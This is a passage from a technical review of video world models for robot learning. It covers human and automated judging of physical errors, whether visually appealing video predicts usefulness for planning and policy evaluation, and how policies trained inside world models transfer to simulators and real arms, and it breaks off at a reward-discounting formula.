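Zhang, Jing and colleagues also recruited 90 people with science or engineering degrees and gave them six training sessions. These experts could play the clips in slow motion, and for each fault they recorded the time to a tenth of a second, the type, the severity and an explanation. Two experts worked on each clip separately, and a senior one settled disagreements. They made 10,990 annotations and found at least one fault in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person ones. They worked only on generated clips, so J can't be calculated for them, and the study doesn't show how often they would have reported faults in real footage.

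The ranking of generators depended on the viewpoint. Kling 2.5 had the lowest share of faulty third-person clips (73.8%), but 96.4% of its first-person clips were faulty. The open model Wan 2.2 was faulty in 90.3% of third-person clips but had the lowest first-person rate, 83.5%. Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest that commercial developers prioritize cinematic looks, which may reduce physical consistency in first-person scenes. This would fit the worry about tuning for appeal, but it is a guess about how companies train their models. It also does not easily explain why Sora 2, a commercial model, averaged fewer faults per first-person clip (1.23) than Wan 2.2 (1.56).

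### Errors that people miss

Untrained viewers in *Physion-Eval* were best at noticing solid objects that moved or changed shape wrongly. They were worse at noticing errors in heat and light and, in first-person clips, errors in friction and flowing material. They also noticed more errors when events were fast. Errors in how a mug slides slowly out of a gripper are therefore hard to notice, because the slide involves friction and little visible movement.

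Some mistakes come from false beliefs about physics rather than poor eyesight. An object released by a moving carrier keeps moving forward as it falls, but people with the straight-down belief, described in the review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, expect it to fall straight down. If a gripper moving at half a metre per second releases a mug 20 centimetres above a bin, the mug lands about 10 centimetres further on. Raters who hold the belief might prefer a clip in which the mug drops vertically, and tuning on their preferences would then make the world model's predictions worse. A robot trained on the model's clips could miss the bin.

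It is uncertain how common such mistakes are with video. *Tangled Physics*, a study of how people reason about knots, notes that many classic errors shrink or disappear when people see realistic moving scenes instead of diagrams. For instance, people are bad at drawing the path of a weight cut from a pendulum, but much better at catching it with a cup on screen. According to the review, however, basic mistakes also occur in familiar, realistic situations.

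Whether people notice errors of speed also depends on the setting. In *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality Simulating Different Levels of Gravity*, when the scene gave plenty of cues to scale and to which way was down, people judged fairly accurately whether a moving object looked natural. Earlier experiments had found that people are poor at telling different strengths of gravity apart against a blank background. A close-up of a gripper over a bare table is probably more like the blank background, so raters might overlook the fast falls that a model could learn from NVIDIA's sped-up robot clips.

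Being sensitive to a physical property is also different from knowing what is physically possible. *The psychophysics of bouncing* cites experiments in which people estimated a ball's elasticity well from its bounces, but notes that these estimates don't show whether people could tell a possible bounce from an impossible one.

Errors in mass and friction are the most serious for a robot because a viewer may see nothing wrong. Suppose a gripper presses on each side of a 300-gram mug with 4 newtons. It holds the mug if the coefficient of friction is 0.5 and drops it if the coefficient is 0.3. The starting image can be identical in both cases, and a clip of either outcome looks right.

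Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, tested this by stating the hidden property in the prompt. They gave four generators the starting frame of a robot video and a description, for example that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. People rated 47 of the 119 resulting clips as mostly or fully plausible, and 34 of those 47 ignored the stated property. One clip in which the tea poured like water received the top plausibility rating. One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34, partly because its robots often barely moved. Without MAGI, 13 of the 26 clips rated plausible ignored the property.

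Whether an error that judges miss matters depends on how the robot uses the prediction. A robot that replans often can correct for a mug that moves slightly too fast in the prediction, but not for a grip that never had enough friction. Some errors that viewers notice, such as a wrong shadow, may hardly matter to the choice of grip.

### Judging robot videos

General video judges may do badly on robots simply because they have seen few of them. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, collected 300 tasks, each with a starting image and an instruction. Four annotators with robotics experience then judged about 2,000 generated videos. They gave a yes or no on whether:

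- objects and robot parts kept their number and identity;
- shapes and materials behaved properly;
- joints moved only as they could;
- solid things stayed out of one another;
- objects moved only when something gripped or pushed them;
- support, falling and collisions made sense;
- the video carried out the instruction.

Chu and colleagues used these labels to train a judge, WorldPhyReward, and had it score 13 generators. Contact and support, which determine whether a mug stays in a gripper, were the two weakest areas for all 13, including the overall leader, Kling 3.0, which averaged 6.60 out of 7.

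The judges were tested on 1,400 human labels kept out of training. About 56% were "yes", so a judge that always said yes would be right 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right 66.8% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.1% and WorldPhyReward 73.7%. Current judges therefore detect some physical errors, but the best result on contact was only 69.7%, from Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores may be slightly too high. GPT-6 Astra wrote explanations for the faults that people had marked, and annotators rechecked any fault it could not explain, which could have removed some that are hard for a model to detect.

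Chu and colleagues also asked people which video they preferred in each of 100 pairs, 50 from generators included in WorldPhyReward's training and 50 from generators that weren't. The table gives each reward model's agreement with people, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Reward model | Familiar generators | New generators | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCon-Physics | 40% (28–54%) | 52% (39–65%) | 46% (37–56%) |
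| VideoReward | 44% (31–58%) | 34% (22–48%) | 39% (30–49%) |
| WorldPhyReward | 78% (65–87%) | 76% (63–86%) | 77% (68–84%) |

With only fifty pairs, the margin of error is wide enough that VideoCon-Physics's 52% is compatible with anything from poor to fairly useful agreement. The test can't rank the two older models, whose order reverses between the sets. WorldPhyReward's lead is too large to be chance, although its training videos came from the same 300 tasks as the test pairs. People could say they had no preference, and a model whose scores never tie gets all of those pairs wrong, so it would score below 50% by guessing. VideoReward's 34% is therefore not evidence that it prefers the worse video.

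In a separate comparison across the 200 test videos, scores from WorldPhyReward had a correlation of 0.62 with people's total physics scores, while those from VideoReward and VideoCon-Physics each had a correlation of only 0.08. VideoReward, also called VideoAlign, guided the tuning of Cosmos-Predict2.5, and VideoCon-Physics guided PhyGDPO's tuning. Both may work better on the everyday scenes they were built for, but on robot videos, a rise in VideoReward's score is almost no evidence that the physics improved.

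*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with 800 videos of robots and human hands. Of 29 existing judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed best with people on physics, with a correlation of 0.61, while the judge family from VideoCon-Physics was again near zero (0.10). Whether a video followed the instruction was easier to judge, and GPT-5.5 reached a correlation of 0.73. A reward that adds the two scores may therefore measure success more reliably than physics.

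Training a specialist judge helps, but less than results on its developers' own benchmark suggest. Ma and colleagues' model, RoboJudge-9B, made judgments about physics that had a correlation of 0.65 with people's in their own test, but 0.43 in Chu and colleagues' test. WorldPhyReward has not yet been tested in this way on another group's labels.

### Better raters and better questions

A fair argument that preferences can teach physics is that developers can train their raters and ask them better questions. Ma and colleagues put 20 annotators through four practice rounds of 100 videos each. The share of identical scores on a five-point scale rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and the share within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%. This makes the labels more consistent, but annotators can also learn to make the same mistakes.

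Large numbers of raters help too. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) gave 459 people a short training module, limited how many videos each one watched and asked for separate ratings on individual physical laws. After they removed careless answers, the rankings of eight generators from random halves of the data had a correlation above 0.90. This is reassuring for benchmarks, which need only averages. Preference tuning needs a judgment on each pair of clips, and the errors of two or three raters don't average out as well.

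How raters understand their task also matters. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people and found that knowing a video might be generated can lead people to search for anomalies instead of watching passively. A rater who is asked which clip is nicer has less reason to search. Slow playback probably also helps by prompting raters to search, but the experts in *Physion-Eval* had slow playback, training and a second opinion together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

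The clearest evidence that specific questions help comes from automated judges. Milkey and colleagues first asked ten vision-language models whether a clip was physically plausible. They then asked about particular faults, such as objects vanishing, floating or moving without contact, and told the models to ignore whether the task succeeded. Eight of the ten improved. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B, ranked a plausible clip above an implausible one 55% of the time with the general question and 75% with the specific ones, compared with 50% for guessing. *PhyMetric* (2026) uses eight yes-or-no questions tailored to each scene. Its check with 50 human annotators favoured scenes whose physics a non-expert could recognise, where the approach should work best.

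Automated judges still often misjudge hidden properties when given better questions. Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 57% when judging whether a clip reflected the stated mass, thickness or friction. Showing the judge more frames did not help in Ma and colleagues' test, where GPT-5.5's agreement with people stayed at 0.62 at two, four and eight frames per second.

### Agreement with people is a doubtful target

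Nearly all these tests treat human judgment as the right answer. That is reasonable for visible errors, such as a mug passing through a gripper. But a judge that agreed perfectly with people would also repeat their mistake of expecting an object dropped from a moving carrier to fall straight down. And when friction determines whether a gripped object holds or slips, the judge would accept either outcome, because people can't see the friction.

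Preferences also reflect things other than physics. WorldPhyReward chooses between two videos by adding up their scores on seven criteria, one of which is whether the video carried out the instruction. As with the rubric in *ROBOALIGN-R1*, an accurate clip of a failed grasp loses a point. Chu and colleagues plan to explore using WorldPhyReward to train world models, where scoring by that total could strengthen success bias. Developers could remove this particular bias without collecting new labels by leaving out the instruction criterion.

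Another option is to show raters what really happened. In *PhysInOne* (2026), 34 people watched a reference video before ranking generated versions of the same scene, partly by how closely the objects matched the path and timing in the reference. This shifts the judgment from plausibility towards fidelity and should help raters catch speed errors they would otherwise let pass. When the outcome is uncertain, using a single reference has the same drawback as scoring against a single recording, so raters would need several references that include drops about as often as they really happen.

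## Whether attractive video predicts useful simulation

Better raters can make a world model's videos more convincing, but a robot that relies on those videos won't necessarily act better. Several groups have measured both video quality and usefulness on the same models, but their results disagree, partly because the groups define these terms differently. None of them compared a model before and after preference tuning.

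### Looking ahead before each move

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-In-World*, let an agent consult a world model before it acts. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent's policy proposes a few plans.
2. Software turns each plan into the input the world model accepts, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or low-level commands.
3. The world model generates what the agent would see under each plan.
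4. A second policy, usually a vision-language model, compares the predictions and picks a plan. The agent acts on it, looks again and starts over.

The agent does this in four kinds of simulated task. In active recognition, it must name a marked object that is partly hidden or seen from a bad angle (551 episodes). In navigation, it looks for the spot where a given picture was taken (144 episodes). It also explores buildings to answer questions, such as how many cushions are on a sofa (184 questions), and controls a robot arm in four manipulation tasks (50 attempts each).

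The measure of visual quality averages an aesthetic score and an image-quality score from two predictors trained to match human preferences, so it is close to what tuning for appeal would raise. Zhang and colleagues plotted success in recognition against this measure and against controllability, which they define as how closely the predicted views match what the agent would have seen. Success rose more clearly with controllability than with visual quality.

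| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.27% | 35.42% | 44.5% |
| Wan2.1, off the shelf | 58.26% | 38.19% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, trained on actions | 62.61% | 45.14% | – |
| SVD, off the shelf | 57.71% | 40.28% | 44.0% |
| SVD, trained on actions | 60.98% | 43.05% | 46.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict2, off the shelf | 55.35% | 36.81% | 44.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2, trained on actions | 60.25% | 41.67% | 45.0% |
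| Runway Gen4, off the shelf | 64.79% | – | – |

Training on recorded actions raised Wan2.1's recognition result from 321 of the 551 episodes (58.3%) to 345 (62.6%). A single gain of that size could be luck, but all six trained generators improved at recognition, and five of the six improved at navigation. The trained models also received commands and a panorama instead of text and a front view. With only a front view, trained Wan2.1 kept most of its gain, scoring 62.25%, while trained SVD scored 57.89%, barely better than the untrained version.

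The training footage did not have to look like the test scenes. Wan2.1 did as well at recognition after training in synthetic homes (62.98%) as after training in scenes from real homes, although it did slightly worse at navigation.

In manipulation, the off-the-shelf generators did not improve the agent's success rate, which was 44.0% to 44.5% with them and 44.5% without any world model. Even the best trained model added only four successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues think that contact and robot movement are much harder to predict than a change of view. The starting policy also matters, because a world model can only help choose among the plans it is given. With a weaker policy, trained SVD raised the success rate from 24% to 44.7%. The table has no comparable figure for an off-the-shelf generator, so it is unclear from these results whether one would have helped that policy.

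### The awkward case of Runway Gen4

Runway Gen4, a commercial generator, had no action training but gave the best recognition result, 64.79%. It also cut the average number of steps from 6.24 without a world model to 4.06, the lowest of any model.

The task probably suits the generator because the agent doesn't have to grip or drop anything. To recognize a door seen edge-on, the agent needs a clear picture of what the door would look like from the front. A generator trained on many doors can supply that picture, and the vision-language model can identify the object in it.

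Runway Gen4's lead over trained Wan2.1 is only 12 episodes, which could be chance, and the navigation and manipulation results don't include Runway Gen4. Still, the result counts against any general claim that polished commercial generators make poor world models. It doesn't show that the polish helped, because Runway Gen4 may also have had more data or a larger network.

Success in this test also depends on parts of the system other than the world model. Replacing the vision-language model with a simple rule, picking the predicted view closest to the goal picture, raised navigation success with trained SVD from 43.05% to 47.92%. This gain was larger than SVD's gain from action training. Running trained SVD 11 times per episode instead of three raised recognition success from 53.36% to 60.98%.

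### A video score that people agree with

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They averaged 16 measures of video into one score and recruited 70 people to judge the videos. They also tested three uses: producing training data for a policy, evaluating policies and planning actions.

The overall video score correlated at 0.825 with human judgments, 0.600 with the videos' value as training data, and 0.360 with success in planning. Shang and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how good a model's video looks and how useful the model is. This fits the older finding of objective mismatch, but the last two correlations rest on only six models. The intervals below use the standard approximation for correlations and assume that the human comparison covers all 14 models.

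| Video score compared with | Correlation | 95% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | 0.825 | 0.52 to 0.94 | 14 |
| Value as training data | 0.600 | −0.41 to 0.95 | 6 |
| Success in planning | 0.360 | −0.64 to 0.91 | 6 |

So the true link between the video score and planning could be strong, absent or negative. The drop from 0.825 to 0.360 could also be due to which six models happened to be tested.

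The video score is also a mixed measure. Besides appeal, it includes depth, the amount of motion and trajectory accuracy, which is how closely the robot arm follows the path in the reference video. The published results allow some of these to be checked separately against each model's average success on the two test tasks.

| Measure | Correlation with value as training data | Correlation with planning success |
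|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Trajectory accuracy | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Image quality correlates only weakly with planning (0.18), and trajectory accuracy predicts planning no better. The weak correlation is therefore no more reason to dismiss image quality than to dismiss trajectory accuracy. Leaving out one model, WoW, changes the image-quality correlation from 0.18 to −0.40.

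For training data, image sharpness correlated with better results, but beauty did not. That would make sense if a policy mainly needs to recognize the objects, but the evidence is weak because it comes from many comparisons among only six models.

The practical results were modest. A policy trained on 25 WoW-generated trajectories per task succeeded 45% of the time at adjusting a bottle and 71% at ringing a bell, compared with 77% and 66% after training on real data. With TesserAct's videos, the figures were 1% and 35%. When WoW was used as a planner, the success rates were only 20% and 21%.

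### Convincing physics, wrong path

People rated Google's Veo 3.1 and the closed Wan 2.6 highest for physical adherence. But both models scored about 0.12 on trajectory accuracy, compared with 0.48 for CtrlWorld, a world model built for robots.

The human raters judged whether the movement looked physically right, whereas trajectory accuracy compares the arm's path with one particular recording. An arm can reach a bottle by another route without breaking any physical law, so the raters were not necessarily fooled. In the terms used for the mug, Veo 3.1 may have produced plausible videos that lacked fidelity.

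The comparison is also uneven. CtrlWorld received the robot's actions, whereas Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 received a text instruction and had to infer the robot's path. Shang and colleagues also fine-tuned every model that had available training code on 2,000 videos from the test domain, but could not fine-tune closed models such as Veo 3.1.

Both differences seem to matter. Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored 0.08 when driven by text and 0.29 when driven by actions. CogVideoX, an open general-purpose generator driven by text, reached 0.35, which suggests that familiarity with the robot can compensate for much of the disadvantage of being driven by text. Neither comparison measures the effect of preference tuning.

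The test of policy evaluation covered only two models. CtrlWorld's predicted success rates for five policies closely tracked the simulator's. The action-driven Cosmos-Predict2.5 tracked them less closely, although it had the higher image-quality score (0.45 against 0.35). Both models overestimated the success of every policy. Shang and colleagues suspect that the models had partly overfitted to successful recordings.

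### A benchmark where visual quality does predict usefulness

The largest study points the other way. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, introduced WMBench, a benchmark for world models that evaluate robot policies. They took 324,000 generated segments from more than 100 teams in a public challenge and joined them into full episodes of about 20 to 30 segments. In each episode, the policy reacts to the generated frames. Human annotators then compared the episode with what the real robot had done and gave it a score:

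| Score | Outcome matches the real one | Video is faithful and stable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | No | No |

Across submissions, a group of visual-fidelity measures had an average correlation of 0.78 with this score. Aesthetic quality and image quality correlated strongly with it, as did subject consistency (0.88), which measures how well the main object keeps its appearance.

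Part of this correlation is built into the score, which gives two points for the right outcome and one for good video. A model that predicts the right outcome 60% of the time with consistently good video averages 2.2. One that is right 90% of the time with consistently poor video averages 1.8, although it would be much better for deciding which policy works. Ma and colleagues would need to report how visual quality correlates with the outcome points alone to settle whether it predicts useful evaluation.

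The range of entries probably matters too. A public challenge attracts some broken models, and video in which the robot dissolves into noise is both ugly and useless for evaluation. Telling broken models from working ones is easier than ranking several good ones, so aesthetic quality could predict usefulness well on WMBench and still be little help in choosing between two competent models.

Some measures of visual quality were misleading even here. Background consistency correlated with the score at −0.45, and photometric consistency, a measure of texture stability, at −0.42. Ma and colleagues explain that a completely still video does well on both measures even though it doesn't respond to any commands. The correlations were negative even though both measures include a penalty for lack of motion. Since preference tuning often reduces motion, a developer who checked a tuned model with these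 measures might mistake damage for improvement.

A vision-language model's rating of physical interaction was not a useful predictor either, with a correlation of −0.11. That agrees with the poor record of general-purpose judges on robot videos.

### Good frames at the start, bad frames at the end

A clip can also look good for a few seconds but fail before the task ends. Ma and colleagues let models continue from their own output for 40 seconds and measured FID, which is lower when generated frames resemble real ones.

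| Model | FID, first 8 seconds | FID, last 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SVD | 143 | 419 |
| Wan2.2 | 216 | 267 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 236 | 261 |
| Wan2.1 | 220 | 317 |
| Wan2.1 with memory | 41 | 122 |

Among the models without memory, SVD had the most realistic frames at the start and by far the worst at the end. A person comparing short clips might well have chosen it. In policy evaluation, the last seconds usually decide whether an attempt counts as a success, so judging models by their opening frames can lead to the wrong choice. The memory that helped Wan2.1 keeps the first frame and a summary of earlier frames available throughout.

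Ma and colleagues used these findings to build their own model, GigaWorld-1. They trained the competing models on the same data, which makes this comparison fairer than most. The larger version of GigaWorld-1 had the highest trajectory accuracy of the eight models (0.36, compared with 0.18 for Cosmos-Predict2.5), but only SVD scored lower on image quality. In a separate closed-loop test on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer overall to the real robot's than those of three challenge entries, which often overestimated success.

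The headline gain of 14.9% over Wan2.2 is less direct evidence because it is a gain in the average of six video measures, including aesthetic quality and image quality, rather than in predicting which policies succeed.

### Measuring the representation instead of the picture

A robot policy built on a video generator may never need a finished picture. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, therefore looked for a predictor of robot success inside the model. They take a set of recorded robot episodes and find, for each one, the ten others whose image and instruction the model represents most similarly. They then find the ten episodes with the most similar arm movement and measure the overlap:

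$$m=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathcal{N}_{\mathrm{sensory}}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_{\mathrm{motor}}(i)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $k$ is ten, and the two sets hold episode $i$'s neighbours. If three of the ten neighbours match on average, $m$ is 0.3. The published score, S², is a weighted and normalized version of this overlap.

S² had a correlation of 0.717 with simulated success across 12 policies built on vision-language models, and 0.718 across six built on video generators. Xie and colleagues could also compare S² with ordinary video measures for three of those six. Across those three, S² had a correlation of 0.999 with success, compared with 0.558 for SSIM and 0.468 for PSNR, which both measure agreement with the recording. Worse video, as measured by FID, was associated with more success.

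Three models are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant, and a measure with no predictive value would still rank them correctly one time in six. The three video measures also assess how closely the video resembles real footage, not whether people like it.

The figure for real robots needs similar caution. Across five policies, S² had a correlation of 0.831 with success, but only when it compared movements over 110 time steps, a length chosen during exploratory analysis. At the seven-step length fixed in advance, the correlation was 0.429.

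In three policies, S² was already high at the first denoising step, when the picture was still mostly noise, and changed by about 6% at most afterwards. This may explain why another system, Fast-WAM, can skip generating the video and still succeed almost as often. For such a policy, how attractive the final frames look is almost irrelevant, but tuning for attractiveness would still change the network that produces the internal features. Nobody has measured S² before and after such tuning.

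### What comparisons between models can show

The models in these studies, like those in the physics benchmarks, differ in more than how attractive their video is. Other differences, such as size and whether a model accepts a robot's commands, can hide an effect of preference tuning or make one seem to exist when it doesn't.

Other differences between tuned and untuned models can distort a comparison of their usefulness. If tuning has no effect, but developers tune only generators that take text, and generators that accept commands raise a robot's success by 20 percentage points, the tuned models will do 20 points worse on average and tuning will look harmful. If tuning lowers success by five points, but only large companies do it and their bigger models gain ten points from size, the tuned models will do five points better and tuning will look helpful. WorldArena's closed models could be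 an example of the first case, and Runway Gen4 of the second.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how a shared cause can link good video to usefulness. They tested the same small Wan2.1 model without the robot's commands and with the commands supplied in different ways. Without commands, its trajectory accuracy was 0.16 and its subject consistency 0.56. When they drew the commands as maps and fed them in alongside the video, the scores were 0.35 and 0.86. Better control improved both the path and the look of the video. Across many models, differences in control alone would make subject consistency predict usefulness, even if raising consistency by some other means did not help the robot.

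A weak correlation therefore means that attractive video is a poor guide when choosing between models. It is not evidence of harm, since making a particular model's video more attractive could still help, hurt or change nothing.

The closest these studies come to a before-and-after comparison of preference tuning is between two generations of NVIDIA's model. Off the shelf, Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored 58.26% on Zhang and colleagues' recognition task, against 55.35% for Cosmos-Predict2, and both scored 36.81% on navigation. NVIDIA's recipe for the newer model includes tuning with VideoAlign, so these results show no sign of serious damage from tuning. But NVIDIA changed much else between the two versions, and the recognition gain amounts to 16 episodes.

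To test this properly, researchers would tune a copy of one generator for appeal, give the original and the copy the same action training, and run both through the same tasks. The platform for this exists, since Zhang and colleagues already compare generators before and after action training. However, reliably detecting a fall in success from 60% to 57% would require about 4,200 independent episodes for each version, compared with the 551 in the recognition task. Running both versions on the same episodes would reduce that number.

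## How policies trained inside world models fare outside them

The main test of a policy trained inside a world model is how well it performs outside that model, either in a conventional simulator, where programmers have written the rules of motion and contact, or on a real robot. In simulator tests, the world model has usually learned from recordings of the same simulator, so a good result shows that it copied the programmers' rules well. A real robot adds friction, camera noise and imprecise motors.

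The studies below changed a world model's physics, its training data or how a policy used it. None of them varied the model's appeal to viewers, but they show how a wrong prediction leads to a wrong action and how much that hurts the policy's performance.

### Seven world models and a simulator

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, trained copies of one policy in seven world models. They collected 3,000 recordings from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator of two-armed robots, and used them to adapt each world model and to train a small network to detect success from an image. The policy, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, learned to imitate 1,000 expert demonstrations, and then a copy practised in each world model with GRPO. They tested each copy in RoboTwin itself on pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle. For comparison, another copy practised in RoboTwin instead of a world model.

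| Where the policy practised | Bell | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation only) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| IRASim | 53.1% | 61.3% |
| OpenSora | 56.3% | 60.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| RoboScape | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| RoboTwin | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Every world model improved the policy, but none improved it as much as the simulator did. The best world model for each task produced 72% of the simulator's gain on the bell and 66% on the bottle. The best model on the bell comes from *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system built for this kind of training.

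Wrong physics may not explain all of the remaining gap. In RoboTwin, the policy learned from the simulator's exact record of success, while in the world models it relied on a network's estimate of success from generated frames. After training in Cosmos-Predict2.5, the policy scored 67% on the bell task when the small network judged success, but only 54% when a vision-language model did.

Some of the smaller gains may not be real. Jin and colleagues trained each policy once, tested it repeatedly during training and reported its best result on those same test episodes. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 episodes per test. The standard error would then be about 3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of ten equally good versions of a policy would score about 5 points above its true rate. Across the three kinds of judge they tried, 9 of the 21 gains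 on the bottle were smaller than that. Ctrl-World's gains of 10 to 16 points are harder to explain this way.

Cosmos-Predict2.5, whose general version NVIDIA tuned with VideoAlign, came fourth on the bell and third on the bottle. The models differ in too many other ways for these rankings to be evidence about the tuning's effect.

### On a real arm

Jin and colleagues also tested policies on a real two-armed robot that had to lift a bottle. Task progress was 10% for the starting policy, 25% after practice in WoVR and 30% after practice in Ctrl-World. Progress includes partial credit for reaching and grasping, so it isn't the same as the success rate. With only ten trials per policy, the difference between the two trained policies could easily be luck.

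Simulator results were a poor guide to real ones in the same benchmark. When policies learned from videos generated by world models instead of practising inside the models, one trained on TesserAct's videos succeeded in 34% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. On the real robot, it failed all ten attempts at pouring water and all ten at wiping a table. A policy trained on videos from another model, Vidar, succeeded in only 22% of attempts on LIBERO but poured water successfully in four of ten attempts on the real robot.

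Training in a world model can nevertheless prepare a policy for the real world better than training in a conventional simulator. Sharma and colleagues trained one copy of their policy in a video model and another in SIMPLER, a simulator built to imitate the same robot setup. They then ran each copy 50 times per task on a real arm.

| Task | Starting policy | After SIMPLER | After the video model |
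|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The video model produced the better policy on three of the four tasks, even though the SIMPLER training included digital copies of the test scenes and tasks, while the video model's training set left those tasks out.

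Differences in appearance may explain part of this. SIMPLER follows explicit physical rules, but its images don't match the robot's camera images, whereas the video model learned from real footage. The rewards also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. Too few attempts in SIMPLER succeeded for an all-or-nothing reward to work, so Sharma and colleagues gave partial rewards at every step there.

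Policies trained in a conventional simulator can also transfer to a real robot arm. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) turned a Cosmos video model into a policy and trained it only on simulated demonstrations with varied textures, lighting and camera positions. The policy succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts on a real arm. It was not trained inside a world model, so its result is a reference point only for simulators.

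Sharma and colleagues also tried a simpler use of generated video, in which the policy imitated the imagined attempts that a vision-language model judged successful. Real success averaged 29% over the four tasks, about the same as the starting policy's, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. This counts against the idea that a world model's errors do the least harm when it is used to generate training data. Imitation may have done worse because the policy copies every failed attempt that the judge mistakes for a success and learns nothing from the attempts judged to be failures.

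### How practice in a world model goes wrong

The most obvious fault is that generated objects move as if the gripper had touched them when it hasn't. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes objects that snap into the gripper before contact. If the gripper misses a mug and the generated mug rises anyway, the policy receives an image of a successful lift and starts to carry the mug away, so it never practises what to do after a miss.

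A policy can also learn to seek out errors in its world model, which is called model exploitation. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to push a cube into a dustpan. Their first world model poorly predicted what happens when the gripper moves in front of the cube, and the policy settled on that useless movement.

Errors also accumulate over a rollout. Jiang and colleagues tested the WoVR world model using LPIPS, a measure of visible difference from the recording, and found that it rose from 0.047 for 128-frame rollouts to 0.091 for 512-frame ones. The three other models they tested were worse at both lengths. Liu, Bai and colleagues left out tasks that needed more than 300 frames because their model's video became too blurred.

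Success bias is harder to notice. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured it by moving a bowl to places that their world model's training data did not cover. The policy failed all 25 attempts in the simulator, but the world model predicted nine successes. Across 100 starting positions in two tasks, some familiar and some not, the policy actually succeeded 55% of the time, while the world model predicted 71%. The network that classified attempts as successes or failures also overestimated success, but only by 3 percentage points on ordinary simulator video, so most of the excess probably came from the generated video.

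Much of this happens because the training data contain mostly successes. Liu, Bai and colleagues trained their world model with and without near misses, in which the robot almost completes the task but fails because of a small position error. On three tasks, the generated outcome matched the real one in 90% to 92% of clips when the training data included near misses, and in only 54% to 66% when they didn't. A model that always showed success would match 50% if half of the test attempts succeeded.

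Success bias slows learning even when the policy isn't exploiting anything. The fast grip really holds the mug 60% of the time, but a world model might show it holding 92% of the time. If attempts were grouped in eights, every attempt would then succeed in 51% of the groups, and the training algorithm would discard those groups. At the true rate, it would discard about 2%. In the remaining groups, many of the rewarded attempts would have dropped the mug in reality.

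### Shorter rollouts, fresh recordings and near misses

Jiang and colleagues accept that a world model will make mistakes and try to limit the policy's exposure to them. At every step, their system, WoVR, gives the world model the most recent frames along with the first frame of the attempt, which serves as a fixed reference for the scene. During training, they add a little noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to handle errors in its own output.

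The policy also starts some of its imagined attempts just before the point where it usually fails. If it tends to lose the mug while closing the gripper, it can practise from there without the world model first having to generate the whole approach. Halfway through training, the researchers record the improved policy in the real environment and update the world model with those recordings.

On LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues gave each method a budget of 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks. The starting policy, trained on one demonstration per task, succeeded 40.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator raised this to 44.6%, the earlier system WMPO to 50.9%, and WoVR to 69.5%. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the initial 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%.

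The fresh recordings mattered more than the extra data. On two groups of tasks, a world model trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy led to 77.5% success. Replacing 1,000 of them with recordings of the improved policy raised this to 82.5%. Before the update, success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. This difference, called the exploitability gap, was smaller after the update.

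*World-VLA-Loop* focuses on what the recordings contain. It pretrains the world model on 35,000 simulated clips, including failures, then adapts it to each new task with about 50 successes and 50 near misses. The world model also learns to predict the reward from its own internal features, which improves the video it generates. Without reward prediction, the generated outcome matched the real one in 68% to 80% of clips on the same three tasks, compared with at least 90% for the full model.

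On a real robot arm, the first round of practice raised success at placing a cup from 13% to 37%, and at pushing the cube from 27% to 40%. Liu, Bai and colleagues then added recordings of the improved policies to the data, including the useless movement in front of the cube, and trained again from the original policy. Success rose to 50% for the cup and 53% for the cube, and the policy pushed the cube more precisely.

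### Discounting doubtful successes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model as it is and reduce the reward when its video seems unreliable:

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

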